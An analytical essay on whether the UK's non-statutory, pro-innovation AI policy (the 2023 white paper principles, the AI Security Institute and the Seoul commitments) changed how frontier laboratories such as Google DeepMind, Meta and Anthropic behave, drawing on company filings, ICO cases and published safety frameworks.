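# Has the UK's pro-innovation approach to AI regulation changed how frontier AI laboratories in London behave?

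## British AI policy, the laboratories in London, and how to recognise an effect

Since 2023 the United Kingdom has governed frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the companies that develop them, without passing an AI law. The government set out what it called a pro-innovation approach in a white paper in March 2023. Ministers would publish principles, and existing regulators would apply them in their own fields. Later that year the government founded an institute to test models, and in 2024 it helped persuade AI companies to sign safety promises. The institute cannot compel companies to act, and companies can drop their promises without breaking the law.

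Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have offices there. Companies in this group have published safety policies and let British officials test models before release, much as British governments asked them to. The British approach may be the reason, but the companies may also have been doing these things already, or a customer, a rival or another government may have given them a reason to. To distinguish these explanations, we need to know who the companies are, what Britain asked of them, and what evidence would show that the requests changed their behaviour.

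### DeepMind, from London start-up to Google division

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Press reports of the price range from $500 million (Silicon UK, *Alphabet To Merge AI Units Deepmind And Google Brain*) to $650 million (ITPro, *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*). According to DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014), all three founders left the board on 24 January 2014 and three new directors joined the same day. Hassabis continued to run the laboratory, but as an executive inside a much larger group.

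The group reorganised in 2019. DeepMind reported in its accounts for that year that it had transferred intellectual property to another group company on 31 October. The property had a book value of nil because of how accountants treat research spending, so the figure does not indicate what it was worth. Days later, an English holding company, DeepMind Holdings Limited, replaced Alphabet, Google's American parent, as the controlling owner listed in Companies House's public register of *Persons with significant control*. Alphabet still controls the whole chain of companies.

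The larger change came in April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its American AI research group. The Next Web described the two groups as internal rivals. Hassabis took charge of the combined unit. In the merger announcement, Google DeepMind (2023) promised to combine its researchers with Google's "computing power, infrastructure and resources" and to produce products as well as research. The unit's best-known product is Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models.

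On 5 August 2026, Demis Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president, and nobody inherited the chief executive's title. According to a staff memo from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, available in The Free Press Journal's *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum*, Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app, and reports to Pichai, while Hassabis has an advisory role.

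Kavukcuoglu works in California. Semafor reported in June 2025 that he would move from London to Mountain View, where Google has its headquarters. Morris writes in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, the Arabic version of a Financial Times interview from late November 2026, that Kavukcuoglu moved to be closer to the company's leadership, especially its co-founder Sergey Brin. Kavukcuoglu said in the interview that he still worked very closely with Hassabis, but acknowledged that Hassabis's priorities had shifted away from research on frontier language models.

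How much power moved with him is in dispute. The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California* argues that the leadership of Google's AI work moved too. Three DeepMind engineers, speaking anonymously to Nolan (2026) for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, also said that authority was shifting towards Mountain View. A Google spokesperson denied it, and said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that the laboratory would keep its research autonomy. Neither unhappy engineers nor a company spokesperson are fully reliable sources on this. But both sides accept that the person in charge of Gemini is based in California and reports to the head of Google, which is probably what matters most for British influence.

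### What "based in London" means

In January 2025 the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which ministers had commissioned Matt Clifford to write, listed "Google DeepMind's headquarters" among the country's strengths in AI. In October 2026 a news report in The Indian Express described Britain as "not home to any major AI developers". Both descriptions are defensible. Clifford was counting the people and firms working in London, and on that measure DeepMind is a large British asset. The news report's description makes sense if a developer's home is where its owner is based. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, came close to the second view in the same report when he spoke of being "reliant on someone else's technology".

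The UK company's filings describe a business unlike the usual picture of a frontier AI developer. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 says the company provides research and development services to other companies in the Alphabet group, which paid it £1,325 million for them that year. It has no employees; other Alphabet companies employ the workforce. Its tangible assets, all furniture and fixtures, had a book value of £176,000. Google LLC, an intermediate parent, has promised in writing to keep it solvent. Neither Hassabis nor Kavukcuoglu is on its two-member board, and one of the current directors joined on the day the founders left it in 2014.

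DeepMind reported using 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and heating for the year across the operations it controls, an average of about 840 kilowatts. That is enough to run offices but not to train a frontier model.

The directors also write that the 2023 merger with Google Brain "had no impact on the operations of the company". This can be true even though the merger created the present laboratory, because the company and the laboratory are different things. The company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, is a contractor to its own group. The laboratory, Google DeepMind, is a business unit with staff and managers in at least two countries. If a British minister asks Google DeepMind for something, its decision need not go through the board of any British company.

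Google DeepMind develops Gemini under Kavukcuoglu, and Google announces the models and offers them to the public. Given the UK company's electricity use, the training must take place in data centres that another part of the group operates. The UK company transferred intellectual property in 2019 and now sells its research to the group, so another Alphabet company probably owns the rights to Gemini, most likely Google LLC. This is an inference from the accounts, as no filing cited here identifies the owner.

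The other three companies have their headquarters in California, OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco and Meta in Menlo Park. Clifford called their London offices "significant" but gave no figures. A company can have staff in London without giving any of them a say over when a model is released.

Having laboratories in London still gives Britain some influence, because British institutions can reach people who work there. Nolan reported that when DeepMind's London staff launched a union drive in May 2026, Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through ACAS, the UK's conciliation service. Ministers also have personal ties to the laboratory. Hassabis was advising the UK government on AI at the time of the 2023 merger. Such ties could make DeepMind more responsive to British requests than its American rivals are, a prediction that can be tested. They could equally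 give the laboratory influence over the government.

### Three instruments without legal force

British policy towards these companies relies on three non-statutory instruments. The government issued or arranged them without legislation, so ignoring them breaks no law.

| Instrument | Date | Addressee | Legal force | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White paper principles | March 2023 | Existing regulators, and companies only through them | None | None of their own; regulators can punish breaches of the laws they already enforce |
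| AI Security Institute (AISI) | November 2023; renamed February 2025 | Developers of frontier models | None over companies; access depends on voluntary agreements | None |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("Seoul commitments") | May 2024 | The companies that signed | None | None, apart from bad publicity |

The principles are general standards for the use of AI, directed first at regulators and only then at laboratories. At a summit co-hosted by the UK and South Korea, companies signed the Seoul commitments, which are promises about how they will assess and manage severe risks. In 2024 the government promised a bill on frontier AI that could have made some of this legally binding, but the bill has not become law.

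AISI is the most substantial of the policy instruments. It grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government set up in spring 2023 with £100 million, and it became the AI Safety Institute that November, at the time of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 the Labour government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name to signal a focus on threats such as cyber-attacks, weapons and crime. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its budget has been about £66 million a year, which is a lot for a government body that tests AI models, and pays for specialists who can do the work.

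AISI's funding does not make it a regulator. It cannot demand a model, hold up a release, fine a developer or order a change to a safeguard. Developers give it access to models before public release under voluntary agreements. In a letter published in September 2026, the institute said Anthropic had made clear to it that no organisation outside the United States had access to a model called Mythos 5.1, The Indian Express reported. A regulator with statutory powers might have ordered the company to hand the model over, but AISI had to rely on persuasion.

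British policy could still work even though the right-hand column of the table is empty. A developer might cooperate because the testers find faults that its own staff missed, because it worries about how a refusal would look, or because it expects a little cooperation now to keep Parliament from legislating later. Any of these would be a real effect of the policy, but from outside it would look very much like a company following its own plans.

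### Constraint, shaping and mere compliance

The effect of a policy on a company is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without the policy. Nobody can observe what the company would have done (the counterfactual), so every claim about an effect is partly a claim about something that did not happen.

A policy can affect a company's behaviour in two ways. It has a *constraint* effect when the company refrains from, delays or stops something it would otherwise have done. An example would be a developer holding back a model for six weeks to repair a dangerous flaw that British testers had found. A policy has a *shaping* effect when the company does what it planned to do, but tests, documents or safeguards it differently. This would be the case if the testers found a smaller weakness, and the developer added a filter and a paragraph to its model card (the developer's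 description of a model, its testing and its known risks) but still released the model on the planned date.

Shaping can be valuable, since a better filter may stop a real attack. But a policy that only shapes does not change the company's largest decisions, such as what to build and when to sell it.

A company can comply with a policy without changing its behaviour, and most of the confusion about policy effects starts there. For example, a developer that has tested whether its models can help with biological weapons since 2022 might promise a government in 2024 to keep doing so. If it keeps the promise, a government that counts kept promises will record a success, even though the promise has so far changed nothing. The promise could still have an effect later if it stopped the company from dropping the tests when money or time ran short. To detect that effect, researchers would have to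 look at a time when the company had a good reason to drop them.

Government requests may also describe what leading developers already do or have decided to do, because governments consult those developers, who know what is feasible, about what to ask of them. Policy then matches practice very closely because the practice shaped the policy. Hassabis's role as a government adviser does not show that this happened in Britain, but it is a reason to check whether the policy came before the developers' decisions before giving it credit for them.

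Similarly, a late release is evidence of constraint only if something connects the delay to the policy. Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised to release it in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and still had not released the model in early August. Three of the engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed Google's failure to give enough priority to coding abilities. Someone who knew only that a laboratory with its headquarters in London had held back its flagship model might have suspected official caution instead.

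### Four grades of evidence

Evidence of a connection between British AI policy and a laboratory's behaviour comes in four grades, which a hypothetical example can illustrate. In March, a British minister asks Larch, an AI developer, to publish a safety report on the day it releases any new model.

The weakest grade of evidence is conduct that matches the request. In June, Larch releases a model with a safety report. This shows little more than that Larch did not defy the minister, because it may have published such reports for years.

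The second grade is conduct that changes soon after the request. Suppose Larch had released five models without any report, and the June model is the first to have one. The minister's request may explain the change, but so may other events that spring. A large customer may have demanded the same document in April, or a rival's report may have made Larch look careless. Timing is a poor guide in this industry because new models, scandals and laws appear somewhere in any three-month period, and a reader can attribute a company's change of course to any of them.

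The third grade requires written evidence or testimony that the request was the cause. An example would be an April email in which Larch's head of policy tells the engineers to write a report because the minister wants one. The value of such evidence depends on who wrote it, when, and for whom. A press release from Larch or a speech by the minister should carry little weight alone, because Larch would gain by flattering the minister and the minister would gain by claiming credit. An internal email written at the time and not meant for publication is far better evidence, but it still shows only that the request played a part. If the customer would have forced Larch to publish by July anyway, the request brought the report forward by a month.

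The strongest grade of evidence is a comparison with companies or models that the request did not cover. Rowan is about the same size as Larch and sells to the same customers, but no minister has asked it for anything. If Larch starts to publish reports on its models while Rowan goes on releasing models without them, customer pressure becomes a much less likely explanation, since the customer would have pressed both companies. A comparison within one company can also help. If the minister asked only about large models, and Larch writes reports for those but not for its small ones, a general change of attitude at Larch is a less likely explanation.

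Comparisons can also mislead. Rowan may have differed from Larch in ways unrelated to the minister. Rowan may also copy Larch's report, in which case the request has influenced both companies and a comparison between them will show no effect. The ranking is therefore a rule of thumb. A frank internal email can be better evidence than a comparison between two companies that have little in common, and having both kinds of evidence is better than having only one.

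Evidence of the top grade is hard to get for British policy because the government made much the same requests of most leading developers at about the same time, and those developers generally offer the same models in many countries. This leaves no clean comparison group of companies that Britain left alone. Evidence of the third grade is scarce because companies seldom publish their deliberations about a release, so the lack of a public document showing that a British request influenced a company is only weak evidence that the request had no effect. Researchers can still compare models that AISI tested with models it did not, British requests with binding rules elsewhere, and DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, with three companies that have only offices there.

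## The five principles of 2023 and the existing regulators

Of the three British instruments, the white paper has the longest route to a laboratory, because ministers addressed its principles to regulators. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) sets out five:

- *Safety, security and robustness.* AI systems should work securely and reliably throughout their lives, and those responsible should keep identifying, assessing and managing the risks.
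- *Appropriate transparency and explainability.* People with a need to know should be able to find out how, when and why an organisation uses an AI system, and to understand how it reaches decisions, as far as the risk warrants.
- *Fairness.* Systems should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- *Accountability and governance.* There should be effective oversight of a system, and it should be clear who answers for it at each stage from design to use.
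- *Contestability and redress.* Where appropriate, people should be able to challenge a decision or outcome that harms them.

Few developers would object to any of the five principles, and the wording leaves a lot of room for judgement. The government also said that its initial approach would create no new rights or routes to redress, so the fifth principle gave injured people no new claims.

### How a principle was meant to reach a company

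The white paper gives the example of a fictional firm, Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software shortlists job applicants. Such software may discriminate against groups that employers have rarely hired in the past. In the example, the government issues the fairness principle. The Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, then work with the inspectorate for employment agencies on joint guidance. The guidance explains what the firm should tell applicants, how it can check for bias and how a rejected candidate can complain. After reading it, the firm adjusts its software.

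If the firm ignores the guidance and its software discriminates, it has broken equality law, and perhaps data protection law. It would have been breaking the same laws before March 2023, because guidance can clarify a law but cannot extend it.

The government could not make regulators apply the principles. It expected to later give them a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles, but even then a regulator could have decided that a principle called for no action in its field. Some regulators told the government that they lacked the statutory basis to consider the principles at all.

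The principles could still have mattered if they had led regulators to use their existing powers sooner, more often or more consistently. Evidence of this would be a regulator opening a case because of the principles, or a company changing a product and citing them as the reason.

### Training and release fall outside

The British framework regulates how people use AI, not the technology itself. In the government's example, a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar application in medical diagnosis. This approach is sensible for shops and hospitals but fits a laboratory badly. A general-purpose model in training is not yet in use in any sector. Once the laboratory releases it, customers can put it to thousands of uses at once, and no sector regulator is responsible for all of them.

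The government acknowledged in 2023 that large language models, the kind of general-purpose model behind chatbots, were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit. It nevertheless decided that specific action would be premature, and argued that putting too much responsibility on the developers of such models would hamper innovation. It considered one measure that would have applied to laboratories directly, a legal requirement to report models over a certain size, but did not propose it.

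*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the UK government's response to its consultation, gives a second fictional case. An accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, Quantum Talent Technologies, which built it on a powerful model from a company outside the UK. That company had trained the model on biased employment records. The tool rejects a clearly suitable candidate, Ms Smith, and she brings a discrimination claim. The law commonly holds the last company in the chain liable, here the accountants, and in limited circumstances the supplier immediately above them. The model's developer is one step further up and would be difficult to hold liable under equality law, even though its training data caused the problem.

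Some regulators have powers over developers. The ICO can act against a developer that misuses personal data, and competition and consumer law applies to developers as well as to the companies that use their models. The medicines regulator can have an unsafe medical device taken off the market, including one that contains AI. But each power covers one kind of harm or product, and none makes it a regulator's job to examine a general-purpose model and decide whether its developer may release it.

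### The February 2024 response

In February 2024 the government mostly added help for regulators. It gave them £10 million for skills and tools, and asked more than a dozen of them to publish their plans for AI by 30 April. It also recruited a central team to look for risks that fell between their remits, and promised to review gaps in their powers. These measures gave developers no new duties, and the principles stayed non-statutory because the government wanted to keep the approach adaptable.

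The government acknowledged that developers of highly capable general-purpose systems "currently face the least clear legal responsibilities", and that regulating AI according to its use might leave them unaccountable. It expected every country to want binding rules eventually, and suggested that British ones might apply only to the few developers of the most powerful models. It would identify these models by the computing power used to train them and by tests of what they could do. The duties might cover transparency about training data, risk management and corporate governance.

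However, the government set demanding conditions for legislating. It would consider a law only if existing safeguards were no longer adequate and it doubted that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively. It also had to conclude that existing legal powers could not deal with the risks and be confident that binding rules would reduce them without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

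These conditions gave laboratories a reason to cooperate, since a developer that kept its voluntary promises made a law less likely. The response contains no evidence that any laboratory reasoned this way. If one did, its cooperation would be due to the prospect of legislation rather than the five principles.

### What an endorsement proves

In her foreword to the response, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, wrote that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had all supported the UK's approach. The government's press release of the same day, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, includes statements from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and the AI developer Cohere, but none from OpenAI or Anthropic. Those two may have expressed their support elsewhere.

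Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, welcomed the policy's balance between supporting innovation and ensuring safe use. She particularly liked the promise of more resources for regulators. In her statement, she did not mention any change DeepMind had made or would make because of the policy.

Companies have a motive to praise a policy that does not constrain them. The government had reported in 2023 that industry strongly supported non-statutory measures because they were flexible and less burdensome. The endorsements are therefore evidence that the companies expected no constraint rather than a lot of it. This evidence is weak, because companies sometimes welcome burdensome rules too, for instance when their rivals will face the same burden or when they fear something worse.

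The endorsements are also hard to interpret because people with quite different aims praised the same document. Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, was pleased that the government recognised the need for new legislation on highly capable systems, but DeepMind may have been praising other parts of the document.

If a laboratory had complained that the transparency principle was forcing it to publish something, that would have been some evidence that the principle affected it.

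### No decision, inquiry or statement credits the principles

No official inquiry, company statement or public decision by a British regulator appears to show that the five principles changed what a frontier developer did. The white paper announced the principles, so it could not contain such evidence. The response came ten months later and could have contained it. Its examples of regulators acting in line with the framework include two documents that regulators wrote, a review of general-purpose models by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and an update to the ICO's guidance on fairness. Where the response mentions enforcement over AI and personal data, the ICO was using data protection law.

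Companies seldom publish their reasons, so a missing document is normally weak evidence. It is somewhat stronger here because the government would have had good reason to publicise a case in which the principles had changed a famous laboratory's behaviour. In 2023 it had promised to monitor whether the framework was working and to develop measures of its success, and it was keen to advertise the companies' support.

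A small influence could still have gone unnoticed. For example, a lawyer at one of the laboratories may have read the ICO's guidance on fairness and asked for a product change without anyone outside knowing. But any evidence of such influence is of the weakest grade, which is conduct that happens to match what the government wanted.

### DeepMind and the Royal Free hospital trust

Existing British law has affected these companies, and the earliest important case predates the white paper. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave DeepMind the personal data of about 1.6 million patients to test a system for detecting acute kidney injury, later known as the Streams app. On 3 July 2017, the ICO announced that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act (*Royal Free*, 2017). Among other shortcomings, the trust had not adequately told patients that their data would be used in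 the test.

The ICO's finding was against the trust, not DeepMind. The law firm A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017) noted that the ICO could have fined the trust up to £500,000 but did not. Instead, the ICO asked the trust to sign an undertaking, a formal promise that it described as "not a statutory regulatory power". The trust had to establish a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would protect patient confidentiality in future trials, assess the effects on privacy and commission an outside audit.

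The effects on DeepMind came through the audit. Dominic King, writing for the company, listed three recommendations that concerned it (King (2018), in *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams*). DeepMind should accept an express duty to warn the trust if it thought the trust's instructions broke data protection law, a change that King called minor. It should also continue to check on staff who had remote access to the systems, and the trust should end an old memorandum of understanding with DeepMind that was no longer relevant. This was a small amount of shaping, in the sense used here. King also wrote that the company looked forward to continuing the collaboration.

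The matter stayed open for two years. The ICO's *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019) reported that the trust had completed the required actions and that the regulator had no outstanding concerns about how Streams was processing data. The ICO disagreed with the audit's reasoning about the duty of confidence that clinicians owe to patients, but that duty comes from the common law, which the ICO does not enforce. Part of even this narrow case, about one app in one hospital trust, therefore fell outside the ICO's remit, and it could only promise to work with other bodies on clearer guidance.

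### Meta's pause in training on British users' posts

The Meta case of 2024 is closer to frontier AI, because it concerned the training of a model. Meta planned to train its generative AI on people's posts on Facebook and Instagram. On 14 June, the ICO's *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024) said that Meta had responded to the regulator's request to pause and review the plans for UK users. By 13 September, Meta had decided to go ahead. The ICO (2024) confirmed that day that Meta had made it simpler for users to object and given them longer to do so, but stressed that it had not approved the processing.

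Meta paused for about three months and then carried on with a better objection process. The pause is an example of constraint, and the new process is an example of shaping. The legal force came from data protection law. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Meta pushes forward using personal data for AI training*, Meta relied on its "legitimate interests" as the legal ground for using adults' data. The law requires a company relying on this ground to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned, who have a right to object. The ICO asked Meta to pause rather than ordering it to, but the ICO has enforcement powers, which AISI does not.

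The evidence that the ICO caused the delay is fairly good, though it was not the only regulator pressing Meta. The Irish Data Protection Commission, working with other EU authorities, also welcomed a pause on 14 June. It said the decision, which covered the EU and the wider European Economic Area, followed intensive engagement with Meta (Irish statement in Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta's AI training model*). Meta said the delay would "also" let it address specific requests from the ICO, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Meta pauses plans to train AI with user data*, which suggests that the European problem came first and Britain's requests were a further reason to wait. Meta might have paused in Britain anyway, to keep its European plans together. The ICO's influence on the changes to the British objection process is clearer, because it had asked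 for safeguards of that kind and Meta made the changes before resuming in the UK.

The outcome fits the white paper's principles well, since Meta had to be more open about its plans and users got a better way to object. But neither of the ICO's statements mentions the white paper or its principles, and the ICO behaved in much the same way in the Royal Free case, six years before the principles existed. In both 2017 and 2024, it was worried that people did not know what would happen to their data, and it obtained changes through a request without a fine. The two cases differ in many ways, including the version of the law that applied and the fact that the ICO dealt with a hospital trust in 2017 and with the developer in 2024, but they suggest that the ICO did not need the principles to act against Meta.

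### Google's search engine

The third case rests on competition law. In its February 2024 response, the government said that a bill then before Parliament would give the CMA more tools for dealing with AI and other digital markets. The bill became the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Under the Act, the CMA can designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity, meaning that its power there is substantial and entrenched, and then impose rules on how it behaves.

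In October 2025 the CMA designated Google in general search for five years. The designation covers AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear above search results, and AI Mode, a conversational form of search. It does not cover the Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the CMA proposed conduct requirements, including one that would let publishers keep their material out of Google's AI summaries.

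Designation does not itself oblige Google to change a product, so any effect would appear in what Google does to meet a particular requirement. These requirements affect frontier AI only where Google puts it into search. They can change what a publisher is able to refuse, and perhaps what a user sees at the top of the page, but they do not cover whether a new Gemini model is safe to release. The CMA would have the same powers if the government had never issued the five principles.

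### What Parliament's human rights committee found

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, published the results of an inquiry that began in July 2025 and took evidence from regulators, major technology companies and the AI minister. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes the legal landscape as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to co-ordinate them. The committee found problems after AI systems are deployed and also before, in how the systems are designed and developed and in how regulators evaluate and test them.

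The committee concluded that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, and that "the law does not target those who actually create and shape the systems". It recommended an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses, all of which the government can reject.

Meta's pause is a partial exception to the committee's conclusion, since the ICO intervened before training started. It could do so because the training material was personal data. It could not intervene on that basis if the concern were that a new model could help someone carry out a cyber-attack.

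The committee was mostly concerned with other harms, such as sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and facial recognition in public places, so its report is not an assessment of frontier laboratories. But the committee identified the same weakness that the government had illustrated with Ms Smith's job application in February 2024. More than two and a half years later, it was asking the government to put responsibility on those best able to prevent harm.

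## Company safety policies from Bletchley to Seoul

The five principles could affect a laboratory only through a regulator. In September 2023 ministers directly asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies, which set out what dangers a company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Most of the large Western developers now have such a policy. The policies are dated and numbered by version, so it is easier to look for British influence in them than in a company's private decisions.

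### The request before Bletchley

Donelan, the technology secretary, asked AI companies for their safety policies ahead of the Bletchley Park summit of 1 and 2 November. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published theirs on 27 October, according to the press release *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The UK government's page of company policies also lists Inflection.

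The government had asked about nine areas, and on the same day it published its own list of good practice for each in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Eight of the areas are fairly ordinary: testing models and trying to break their safeguards, sharing information with governments, protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft, handling outsiders' reports of flaws, labelling AI-generated material, researching risks, watching for misuse, and checking training data. The remaining area, "responsible capability scaling", matters most here. A company that practises it decides in advance how much danger it will accept from a model, which safeguards it will add as its models improve, and when it will pause because the safeguards are not ready. TechInformed reported that Donelan had invited developers to submit plans for this.

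Some of the government's advice was demanding. It wrote that thresholds should rest on "specific, testable observations", so that people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It also wrote that a developer should tell the authorities when a model crosses a threshold, and again before releasing it. But it said it was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies", and that companies were best placed to judge which ones applied to them.

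Much of the list originated with the companies. By the government's own account, six of the nine areas matched voluntary commitments by many leading companies that the White House had announced in July 2023. Responsible capability scaling was not among those six, but the press release described it as "something several are already putting into action". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) says that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had introduced the idea earlier in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September, the same month as Donelan's request. Companies rarely write such a policy in a few weeks, so Anthropic's was probably well advanced before she asked.

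The government's request did prompt answers. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* reproduces what the company told the government in a letter of 5 October, which it would not have written without the enquiry. This is good evidence that the request led Anthropic to describe its practices, which is much less than changing them.

DeepMind's answer seems to have been similar. *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Google DeepMind)* (2023), a machine-written summary in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, mentions model testing, information sharing and oversight by a Responsible AI Council. No editor had checked the summary. It does not describe any of these measures as something DeepMind started because a minister asked, though so short a summary could easily have left that out.

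### Eight promises and a deadline

On 21 May 2024, at the summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said they would ensure transparency and accountability, according to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). The full text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight clauses. In plain words, each company promises to:

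- *Clause I.* Assess a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It should consider outside testers' results, again as appropriate.
- *Clause II.* Set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, explain how it chose them, and check how close its models are to crossing them.
- *Clause III.* Explain how it will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds, including protection for unreleased weights.
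- *Clause IV.* Set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can bring the risk back down, it will not develop or release the model at all.
- *Clause V.* Keep investing in its ability to do all this.
- *Clause VI.* Keep to the first five clauses, and assign the staff, responsibilities and resources that this takes.
- *Clause VII.* Tell the public how it is carrying out the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. It should share more detail in confidence with trusted bodies, such as its home government.
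- *Clause VIII.* Explain how outsiders, including governments and academics, take part in assessing its risks, "if at all".

The companies also promised that before the next summit, in Paris, they would publish a framework showing how they would do these things. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. The companies could change their approach later if they explained the change publicly.

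Clause IV binds each company only to thresholds that the company sets and can revise, although the clause looks like the strictest of the eight because it could stop a model altogether. Clause VIII is easy to satisfy, because a company can truthfully explain that nobody outside takes part.

The promises define a company's "home government" as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Google signed them, not Google DeepMind, so the home government of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta is the American one. This is awkward for Britain, which helped to arrange the promises but is not the natural recipient of confidential information from any of the four. A company may still share information with the British government as another trusted body.

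### Which signatories published a framework

METR noted in the first edition of its comparison, in August 2024, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies when they signed the Seoul commitments. Four more companies later joined the original sixteen. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve published frameworks and six signatories without one. The remaining two, IBM and Samsung, published documents of another kind. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung wrote about the safety of AI that runs on its devices.

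| | Original sixteen signatories | Four later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | None |
| First framework after the summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Another kind of document | IBM, Samsung | None |
| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Minimax |

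The second row is the best evidence in this area that a British request changed what companies did. METR's March 2025 edition already covered twelve companies, so all nine newcomers published within about ten months of the summit, a period that includes the February 2025 deadline. Other governments were making related requests, but neither the G7's October 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI nor the White House commitments included a request for a framework by that date. The deadline is therefore a good explanation for why so many companies published around then.

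Meta is one of the nine newcomers. It had answered Donelan's request in 2023 but, unlike Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had no detailed policy at the time of Seoul. It had one by March 2025, in which it commits to stop developing a model that reaches its critical risk threshold if it cannot reduce the risk. Meta may have been planning such a policy anyway. The dates are weak evidence, but Seoul probably led Meta at least to publish it earlier.

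Britain also shares the credit with South Korea and with France, whose own summit supplied the deadline.

Comparing signatories with other companies gives a little evidence about whether signing the commitments led companies to publish frameworks. Stelling and colleagues name Alibaba and DeepSeek as developers that did neither. But companies chose whether to sign, and those that already planned to write a framework had less reason to refuse. Signing was not enough by itself, since six companies signed but did not publish a framework.

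The frameworks that companies did publish were often incomplete. METR found in December 2025 that nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Cohere's had none of the three. The Seoul text allows companies to define thresholds in other ways, such as through estimates of risk, so a framework without capability thresholds does not necessarily break clause II. A framework with no conditions for halting anything is harder to reconcile with clause IV. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded days after the deadline that most of the signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fully kept their promise.

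### How DeepMind's framework works

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, centres on what the company calls critical capability levels. To set one, staff work out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identify the minimum abilities it would need. The framework has levels for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for cyber-attacks, for harmful manipulation of people's beliefs, and for AI research.

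Suppose Google trains a new model that is unusually good at hacking. The model reaches the critical level for cyber if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to add to the expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Before the first outside release, staff run early-warning tests based on specific attack scenarios. They give the model tools and extra computing power, because a real attacker would do the same. They also set an alert threshold somewhat below the critical level, so that a later version does not reach that level unnoticed between assessments.

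If the model triggers the alert, staff judge how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. The plan usually consists of safeguards, but staff may also move the alert threshold if they decide that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable.

A model that reaches the critical level needs two kinds of protection. Security measures make its weights harder to steal, and Google grades them on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. Deployment measures make the released model harder to misuse, for instance by training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring accounts and fixing flaws that let users get round its safeguards. Staff then write a safety case, an argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and "the appropriate governance function" must agree before an outside release. For misuse risks, Google needs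 the deployment measures only for that release, and can keep developing the model and using it internally without them.

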